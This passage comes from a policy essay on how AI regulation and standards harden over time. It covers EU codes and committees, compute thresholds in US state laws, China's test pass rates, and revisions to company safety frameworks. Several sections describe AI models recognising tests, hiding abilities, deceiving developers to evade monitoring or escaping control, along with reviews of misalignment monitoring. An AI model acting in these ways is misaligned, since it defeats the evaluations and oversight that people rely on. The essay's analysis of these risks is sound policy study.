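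Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code, with contributions from about 1,000 participants. They started in autumn 2024 and published the final text in July 2025, about ten weeks late. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it that summer. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The Code has a weaker legal effect than a standard. A provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance but gets no presumption of conformity. The Commission could originally have approved the Code by a formal legal act that gave it general validity throughout the EU. Lawmakers removed this power in 2026, reasoning that a document with such limited effect did not need such approval. Regulators still assess whether a code is adequate, but they can no longer turn it into something that only another legal act could change.

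Several provisions of the safety and security chapter look like compromises:

- Signatories must define levels of risk, describe them in terms of a model's capabilities and justify which levels they accept. The Code does not set a common limit, so two companies can accept different risks and both comply.
- Signatories must let qualified outsiders evaluate a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe. They may also go without if they searched early enough, found nobody suitable and told regulators.
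- Companies must publish summaries of their safety documents only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Each provision had a reasonable justification in 2025. Regulators had no agreed measure of acceptable risk, and few organisations could evaluate the most advanced models. The chapter's preamble acknowledges that the best methods for making such models safe are still evolving. But the provisions may outlast these justifications. If dozens of competent evaluators exist in 2029, an exception for companies that cannot find one will no longer be needed.

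Later standards have not copied these compromises, because there are no standards for general-purpose models. JTC 21's current drafts cover high-risk systems. The standards and the Code will still both affect a company that builds a recruitment agent on another firm's model, since the standards will apply to the agent and the Code covers the model.

Once the Commission requests a standard, the committee writing it is likely to copy the Code, because companies will have run the Code's procedures for years and their experts will bring those procedures to the committee. Under the Act, providers may rely on codes of practice until a harmonised standard is published, so the Code is openly provisional, but there is no date for replacing it. If the Commission sent a request now and the first standard took as long as the one on quality management, it would appear in about May 2030, nearly five years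 after the Code.

The gap in speed is partly due to method. Experts drafted the Code in about nine months, and the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, can organise a revision without the consent of national standards bodies. The Code should therefore also be quicker to correct. However, the companies that comply with it can influence any revision because they can withdraw their signatures.

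### Who takes part, and who can watch

As in the trigraph dispute, much depends on who sits on the committee, and estimates of JTC 21's makeup conflict. Euronews (2025) reported a Corporate Europe Observatory count of 143 members, of whom some 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. US companies were well represented, including Microsoft and IBM with four members each.

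The committee's Inclusiveness task group sent members a questionnaire in March 2025. According to the Commission, the results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the total. This is closer to the first count than it sounds, since that count leaves 45% for everyone outside companies and consultancies. The remaining difference could depend largely on whether self-employed consultants count as independent, or on who answered the questionnaire. The Commission has no official figures, and the member list on the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

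Member counts are also a poor measure of who influences the text. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the Inclusiveness task group. The EU funds some of this participation, paying ETUC an average of €366,000 a year and the consumer organisation ANEC €1.37 million for work on standards of every kind. The Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process. A large company can more easily pay an engineer to attend meetings for three years.

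The Commission defends a strong industry presence in standard-setting on the grounds that the work is highly technical and companies are the main users of the standards. This is a fair argument for drawing on industry's expertise, but a weaker one for letting industry help decide how much protection to require, because the standards also affect people who do not use them, such as applicants rejected by a biased recruitment tool.

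Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, and to make consultants name their clients. The Commission replied that disclosure would damage the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. It also refused to extend the conflict-of-interest rules for its own advisory groups to these experts, because the rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems.

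The legal argument is about when a standard becomes law. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission interprets this as covering standards only after it has cited them in the Official Journal. On that reading, the public gains a right to read a standard when it has become hardest to change. Outsiders can read the draft earlier, during the enquiry, but they can't see the alternatives the committee rejected. Even the trade unions' bulletin on the work, ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), states that current projects are confidential and refers readers to their national bodies for details.

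In April 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, asked for a meeting to find out whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies (Anjinho, 2026). She closed the inquiry on 25 November. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) records that she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them.

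The European Ombudsman nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and added suggestions. Her office announced this on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission, and the Commission does not run the standards bodies, so any change depends on persuasion. The request came after the first standard had appeared but before the others, so a quick response could still affect most of the set.

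### Which parts are hardening

None of Europe's AI standards meets the test for lock-in yet, mainly because they are too new for a proven alternative to exist. What has built up around each part is an early sign of where lock-in could develop.

| Part | What already depends on it | What a change would take | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of harmonised standards to fill in the law | The high-risk rules, and EU product law since 1985 | New legislation | Firmly established |
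| Start dates for high-risk rules | Companies' plans, and the exemption for existing products | New legislation | Fixed, but lawmakers have moved them once |
| Quality-management standard | Companies' early preparations and the drafts that must fit it | A new edition and a new assessment by the Commission | Starting to harden |
| Other high-risk standards | Little outside the committee | Agreement in JTC 21 | Open until publication |
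| Code of Practice | Signatories' internal procedures | A revised code that companies will sign | Hardening through use |
| Standards for general-purpose models | Nothing | A request from the Commission | Open, with the Code as the likely starting point |

Legislation has been easier to change than the table might suggest. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules less than eight months after the Commission proposed the delay, while the committee needed 41 months for its first standard. But a delay saves companies money and needs no technical agreement. Tightening a standard costs companies money and requires a text that experts will accept, so the speed of the 2026 regulation is poor evidence that the EU could correct a weak standard equally fast.

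The quality-management standard is the best place to look for early signs of lock-in, though it was published only a few weeks ago. Companies don't need it until December 2027, and few can have rebuilt their procedures around it. If the risk-management group finds that the published text hinders its work, the committee can still reopen it fairly easily. That will be harder by 2028, when auditors will have trained on the standard and other committees may have based their own standards on it.

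## Thresholds and tests written into AI law

Europe's committees are still working out the details of the high-risk rules, but lawmakers have written some details, usually numbers, directly into AI statutes. The EU, California and New York all decide whether special safety rules apply to a model by how much computation was used to train it. California and New York also set the number of casualties and the amount of damage that make a risk catastrophic. In China, a standards committee set how many questions a safety test must contain and how many answers must be acceptable. Numbers are easy to copy, and several of these have been copied from one text to another, sometimes into rules with heavier consequences.

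### A placeholder that outlived its order

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the Commerce Department about their most powerful models, including the results of safety tests. The order left the department to define which models counted and to keep that definition current. Until the department defined them, the order set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The department proposed a rule in September 2024 that kept this threshold, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

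By then state legislators were using the figure. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined it with a training cost of more than $100 million. The next year California passed a milder law, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the first of its kind in the country. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the same phrase Biden's order used.

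New York's RAISE Act originally used the same two conditions as SB 1047, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating an amendment, and she signed the amendment in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment replaced New York's definitions with California's.

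| Rule | Computation | Further condition | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | None, but the Commission can add smaller models | In force |
| SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed |
| RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Replaced before it took effect |
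| SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Yearly revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | 10^26 | Yearly revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

New York's legislators copied from California's findings as well as its definitions. California's law opens with the finding that the state "is leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research". The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the amendment as printed in January, opens with the same sentence about New York. But it omits California's finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". That finding amounts to an admission that the threshold is provisional.

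The original RAISE Act also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a more capable one. That provision would have covered certain models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, but New York dropped it when adopting California's wording.

EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute in December 2023, at the end of their bargaining over the AI Act, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was one of very few models large enough to cross it. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission, which presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The developer can contest this, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California and New York have neither option, so coverage there depends on the compute threshold alone.

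### Why lawmakers count computation

Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and capability makes some kinds of harm possible. Computation also has practical advantages. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise the legislature each year on updating the law's definitions, and it lists criteria for a good definition. Developers should be able to determine early, ideally before training begins, whether the law will cover them, and the calculation should be simple and verifiable by outsiders.

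A computation threshold meets these criteria well, but a capability threshold meets them badly because nobody can test a model before it exists. The department must also consider whether a definition still picks out models at the frontier, so it can recommend a change, but three of its instructions favour measures that resemble the current one.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether a model exceeds a computation threshold. Leading developers rarely publish how much computation they used, so outsiders have to estimate it from clues such as the size of a data centre and the length of a training run. SB 53 also counts later training by anyone who modifies an existing model. If a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own, it has crossed the threshold, but it can only know this if the original developer disclosed the first figure.

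### How a fixed number drifts

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of f each year, an ability that takes C operations today will take C / f^t operations after t years.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated f from language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which makes f about 2.8, though the uncertainty range for the halving time was wide, from five to fourteen months. The price of using a finished model is a different measure, and it is often estimated to fall much faster.

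Suppose that some dangerous ability takes 10^27 operations to train at the start.

| Years later | Operations needed | Covered at 10^26 (California, New York)? | Covered at 10^25 (EU)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.44 × 10^26 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.16 × 10^26 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0.06 × 10^26 | No | No |

For the first eight months, the state laws also cover models trained with a fifth of the necessary computation, which lack the ability. After about 27 months, they start to miss models that have it. The EU's lower threshold does not start to miss them until about 53 months, but it covers many more harmless models until then. If the halving time were five months, the state laws would start to miss models with the ability after 17 months, and if it were fourteen months, after almost four years.

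These dates are only illustrations. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and nobody knows whether the computation needed for other tasks, such as designing a pathogen, falls at the same rate. Their data also end before developers began to rely heavily on later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes.

Defenders of the threshold can reply that it only has to catch the first models with a dangerous ability, which will almost certainly come from the companies that spend the most. By the time a small developer can match them, governments will have had two or three years to prepare. This argument works for dangers such as software flaws, which owners can repair, but less well where defence is slow or expensive, as it may be for biological weapons.

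Rising training budgets have the opposite effect, bringing ordinary models over the threshold as well. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by the middle of 2025. A threshold that once covered only the most advanced models therefore comes to include many less advanced ones, while missing efficient new models. The revenue condition in the American laws limits the first problem. A small company with a model above 10^26 has to publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but only a company with more than $500 million in revenue has to publish a full safety framework.

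The 10^26 threshold is probably easier to raise than to lower. Few companies have built anything around the number itself, and one that trains far above it would hardly notice if legislators doubled it. Raising it would be like changing the six-character limit on names in C, which a committee could do without breaking anyone's work. But keeping up with cheaper training means lowering the threshold, which would bring in companies the law doesn't now cover, and they would have a reason to object. Each law that copies the number also adds another legislature that has to act. OSHA's copied exposure limits went out of date in much the same way.

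### More than 50 people or $1 billion

SB 53 obliges large developers to assess catastrophic risk, and it defines the term with two more numbers. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
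- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model escaping the control of its developer or user

The phrase "single incident" could exclude very large losses. A model that acted alone and cheated 200,000 people out of $10,000 each would cause $2 billion in losses, but the definition would not cover any of the frauds if a court treated each one as a separate incident. A fall in a company's share price, however large, does not count as damage.

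California's legislators gave no reason for either figure in the findings that open the law. New York originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the amendment replaced this with California's figure, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The change made the definition stricter, but Cooley notes that the amended act relies on transparency and reporting rather than prescriptive limits on deployment. In both states, the definition mainly determines what companies must assess, disclose and report, so a poorly chosen number does limited damage. Casper and colleagues made the same argument about computation thresholds that only trigger registration.

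The same figures have since appeared in a proposal where they would matter much more. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, a shorter list than California's. Politico reported that the language mirrors the California laws.

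California used the 50-person figure to define which risks companies must write about, while Anthropic's draft would use it to limit when the government may intervene. The government could not use this power against a model likely to kill 40 people. It also could not use it against a model likely to kill thousands at an uncertain date, because the draft requires the risk to be imminent. Legislators who accept the figure because two states already use it would be adopting a compromise that those states made for a different purpose.

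In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now, and that passing it could forestall stronger regulation later. An Anthropic spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June. Without a definite limit, officials could block a product on vague suspicion, but that is not a reason to set the limit at 50 rather than 10 or 500.

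### What Congress might fix in statute

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced models, and none was law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who would test the models and by what standard:

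| Proposal | Who would evaluate models | What would bind developers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government, and liability for a model's unintended actions against others |

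The regulator or the evaluators would write most of the technical content later. An agency could then correct a poor test without asking Congress, though it might face the kind of court challenges that slowed OSHA. Congress would decide how testing is organised, above all whether the evaluators are private or public, and those decisions could be harder to change than any numerical threshold. If private organisations do the testing, they will train staff, write software and sell certificates around particular methods. Like the auditors of management standards, they would have something to lose when a method changes.

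Supporters of private verification think it would prevent stagnation. In a statement on the FRONTIER Act published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, said that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He favours competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could keep tests up to date if customers wanted demanding ones, but developers that choose their own verifiers may prefer lenient ones. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive for leniency, but evaluators would still want repeat business.

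The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating the pace of development. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could require companies to set limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described the proposal as a floor for state laws, "built to adapt as the technology changes". The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the measures would take 18 months to start. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the computation needed for a given ability would fall almost fivefold in that time.

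None of the three would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. A June draft called the Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

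If Congress leaves state law alone, the 10^26 threshold will stay in force in California and New York alongside any federal definition. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to align its advice with a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes, so if Congress adopted the states' number, California could cite federal law as support for keeping it. No federal definition exists yet, and bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

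### China's pass rates

China went further than either the EU or the American states by specifying the format of a test. In February 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published TC260-003, a technical document on generative AI services. It tells providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, many of them about political and social content. The provider puts at least 1,000 of these questions to its model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

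These round numbers only roughly fit any particular danger. A service can pass with one unacceptable answer in ten, whether those answers are mildly offensive or seriously harmful. A service whose true rate of acceptable answers was 89% would pass a test of 1,000 random questions about one time in six.

A technical document of this kind can serve as a stopgap while a committee prepares a full standard. The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in April 2025 and took effect that November. It appears to have kept the main question counts and pass rates. Companies had already built question banks and run assessments, because Chinese regulators expect a safety assessment before a provider opens a service to the public. Changing the figures would have meant redoing some of that work. But the 14 months between the two documents were too short to show that the old figures were wrong, so keeping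 them is weak evidence of lock-in.

China's TC260-003 recommends that providers refresh the test questions at least once a month, a feature that lawmakers elsewhere might want. The questions go out of date faster than the size of the test and the pass rate, which stay fixed.

### How tests age

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, sets out what a trustworthy evaluation of a general-purpose model would need and warns that rigid standards could do harm because the field is so young. Small changes in the wording of questions produced substantially different scores, and the same model could score differently on repeated runs of the same test. A law that named one version of a test would make these accidental differences part of the legal standard.

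Tests also become less useful over time. The simplest cause is saturation, when most models score near the top and the test no longer separates them. Writing questions that are hard for models delays this only briefly.

The scoring method also affects when a test saturates. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 98% of the time and makes its mistakes at random. If testers ask each question once, it scores about 98%. If they ask each question ten times and give credit only for ten correct answers, it scores about 82%. The model would meet a 95% pass mark under the first method but not the second. A law that includes a test therefore has to specify the scoring as well as the questions. The lower figure is usually more informative for safety, because one failure can be enough to cause an accident.

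Test questions can also leak into training data, because developers train models on large amounts of internet text that may include questions people have discussed or copied online. A model can then answer correctly without having the ability the question was supposed to measure. Paskov and colleagues point out that this becomes more likely the longer a test is in use. Wide adoption, which makes an ordinary standard more valuable, can make a published test less reliable.

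A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a developer's new model misbehaves less often than the previous one in the same test scenario, but also mentions more often that the scenario looks like a test. Whether the improvement is real or the model behaves better only when it detects a test cannot be determined from the scores alone, and the problem could grow as a test becomes familiar. A version of this problem affects SB 53. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring if this materially raises catastrophic risk, but not if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. The exception is sensible because those tests are meant to provoke deception, but it makes reporting depend on developers noticing the same conduct elsewhere.

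Finally, a test result can go out of date even when the model stays the same. Paskov and colleagues note that extra tools, further training and better prompts can all change what a model does. Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests, but anyone who downloaded the model could cheaply remove its safeguards with a little more training.

Which way the error runs depends on what the test measures:

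| What happens | Test for a dangerous ability | Test for safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Models reach the top score | Every model counts as dangerous, and the worst no longer stand out | Every model passes, and the best no longer stand out |
| Questions leak into training data | The model looks more dangerous than it is | The model looks safer than it is |
| The model recognises the test | The model may hide its ability | The model looks safer than it is |
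| Better tools or prompts appear | An old result understates the danger | An old result may miss new ways around the safeguards |

Outdated tests of safe behaviour nearly always make AI systems look safer than they are, whereas outdated tests of dangerous abilities sometimes overstate the danger. Results on the safe-behaviour tests also look better every year, so the people who rely on them have little reason to suspect a problem.

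### When a law or contract names an old test

California and New York avoided this problem by naming no tests. Each large developer writes its own framework describing how it assesses dangerous abilities, and faces a civil penalty if it does not follow that framework. In California the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. A test named in a framework therefore has some legal force, but the company can replace the test by publishing the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The penalty may also lead lawyers to describe tests vaguely, because vague commitments are harder to violate.

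Specific tests can still enter the law indirectly, through published standards. Both states require developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If a standards body publishes a particular test, companies are likely to cite it, and auditors and courts may come to treat it as normal practice.

Contracts have fewer safeguards. Suppose a city signs a five-year contract in 2027 for a chatbot that must refuse 95% of the requests on a published list of 1,000 harmful ones. By 2029 the list has circulated widely, and the supplier's latest model refuses 99% of the listed requests but only 80% of new ones on the same subjects. The supplier is still complying with the contract. To get a better test, the city has to reopen the contract, and the supplier can ask for money or concessions in return. Other cities may meanwhile have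 copied the clause because lawyers had already reviewed it.

Leaving the test open also has a drawback, because a company can then choose one that flatters its model. Abdu and Jacobs make this complaint about current practice. A named test lets buyers compare suppliers and lets companies know in advance what they have to do. It is a problem mostly when the law treats a pass as sufficient. Failing an old test remains informative even when passing it no longer is, since a model that cannot refuse requests that have been public for years probably has serious faults. A lawmaker could therefore keep an old test as a minimum and require a newer one as well, though companies would then have to run both.

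The regulator could also keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, which slows leaks and makes the test harder to recognise. But developers and outside researchers could not then check whether the questions were fair or whether each new version was as hard as the last. A company that failed might go to court to see the questions, and if it won, the regulator would need new ones.

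## Is weakening a greater risk than lock-in? Company safety frameworks

California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework, a type of document that AI companies invented for themselves. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. The companies' revisions since then show what happens to early safeguards when a company can change them without anyone else's agreement.

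### From threshold to decision

A framework ties each capability threshold to a test, safeguards and a decision on whether to continue training or release the model. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards for this threshold include programs called classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

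The thresholds are written in ordinary words, which leaves room for argument. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* that observers could reasonably disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon means in OpenAI's first framework. Anthropic (2026) had the same difficulty with its own thresholds. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but a pass does not show that the risk is high. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, in May 2025.

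### OpenAI's version of April 2025

OpenAI's first framework, the "Beta" of December 2023, rated models on four levels of risk. The company promised not to release a model still rated above "medium" after safeguards, and not to continue developing one rated above "high". The April 2025 version kept only two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, the danger that a model could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale, under the framework, and said its usage rules and misuse investigations would cover it.

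The most disputed change concerned competitors. OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The reasoning relies on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what is already available. Withholding a model protects few people if anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere.

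Critics replied that such a clause lets the least careful developer set the level for everyone. If two companies have one, each can cite the other's release. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed that the company had relaxed its requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models (those given further training for a particular purpose) without including this in its list of changes.

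### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy contained a stronger promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. It called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of the policy up to May 2026, with notes on what changed:

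| Date | Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Full tests every six months instead of three, and a new threshold for models that speed up AI research | Mixed |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Stricter |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | Security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | No promise to pause regardless of competitors, but regular risk reports and some outside review | Looser on action, stricter on disclosure |
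| April 2026 | 3.1 | Clearer wording of the AI research threshold | Little change |
| April 2026 | 3.2 | The company's trustees can request outside review and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| May 2026 | 3.3 | Reworded threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon | Unclear |

Anthropic gave three reasons for dropping the promise in February 2026. Its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments that a danger had arrived. The political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. And one company could probably not achieve the strictest safeguards alone, since RAND had described its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it would meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

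Anthropic also argues in the new policy that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic conceded in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise because of a disadvantage it expected, not one it had already experienced.

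Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. One is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The other is when every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither case covers a close race in which at least one developer is careless. That may be the most likely situation. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

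The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. The critics have a point, because a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company. A promise that applies only when competitors are far behind or equally careful gives little protection when it is needed. Anthropic's best answer is that a pause by one company might not make the world safer. That may be true, but the company could have foreseen it in 2023.

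The dispute grew in November 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The day before, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatories within a week. They included Nobel laureates and, according to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the entrepreneur known as Beff Jezos, who campaigns for faster AI development. Such a mixed group probably agrees that Anthropic's image is misleading, but not that its pledges should be stricter.

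Anthropic announced the February change and explained it at length, so "quietly" is an unfair description. The word better fits the company's handling of cyberattacks, which the 2025 policy listed as a possible danger with a threshold to be set later. The 2026 rewrite dropped the category without setting one. The statement also singles out Anthropic, although OpenAI had made its own requirements depend on competitors ten months earlier. The organisers say they did so because only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company.

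Less than two weeks later, Anthropic paused anyway. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it might last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

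The delay is evidence that a company can pause unilaterally despite competition, though six weeks is short and one morning's share price proves little. The delay also shows that a company's conduct can be stricter than its written framework. But Anthropic chose the length and conditions, and could have chosen not to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a general halt and argues for slowing down through legislation. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model may help build its successor, and Anthropic will try a 14-day period.

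### What outside reviewers could check

Anthropic replaced part of its promise with disclosure. Under the 2026 policy, it publishes a risk report every three to six months. Outside experts must review the report if it covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several sections so far.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It says that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, that the company's tests would probably have found severe misalignment, and that monitoring would probably catch much of what the tests missed.

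Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk in July had indeed been low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

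This criticism is more serious than the agreement on low risk implies. A "low" rating carries little information if the method would have given the same rating when the risk was high. And if the models are safe mainly because they are weak, that reassurance will stop applying as they improve, which they do every few months. METR based its review only on Anthropic's internal report and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

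METR had much better access for its November review of another section, on the risk of AI automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk in July was low, but adds that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted METR's wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative so as not to help competitors. Readers therefore cannot check most of the evidence behind METR's verdict.

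Disclosure has also revealed weakening that would not show up in revisions to a framework's text. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's admission in August that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Outsiders might never have learned of this without the risk report.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that this sort of drift can happen without bad faith. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, NASA's engineers had repeatedly found damage to the seals in its booster rockets. Each flight that landed safely made the damage seem more acceptable, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was dangerous. Barkett and colleagues see the same conditions in AI companies, which write, carry out and enforce their own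 safety rules under commercial pressure. They chose three well-documented disasters, so their cases show how such drift works but not how often it ends badly.

### A proposal for common thresholds

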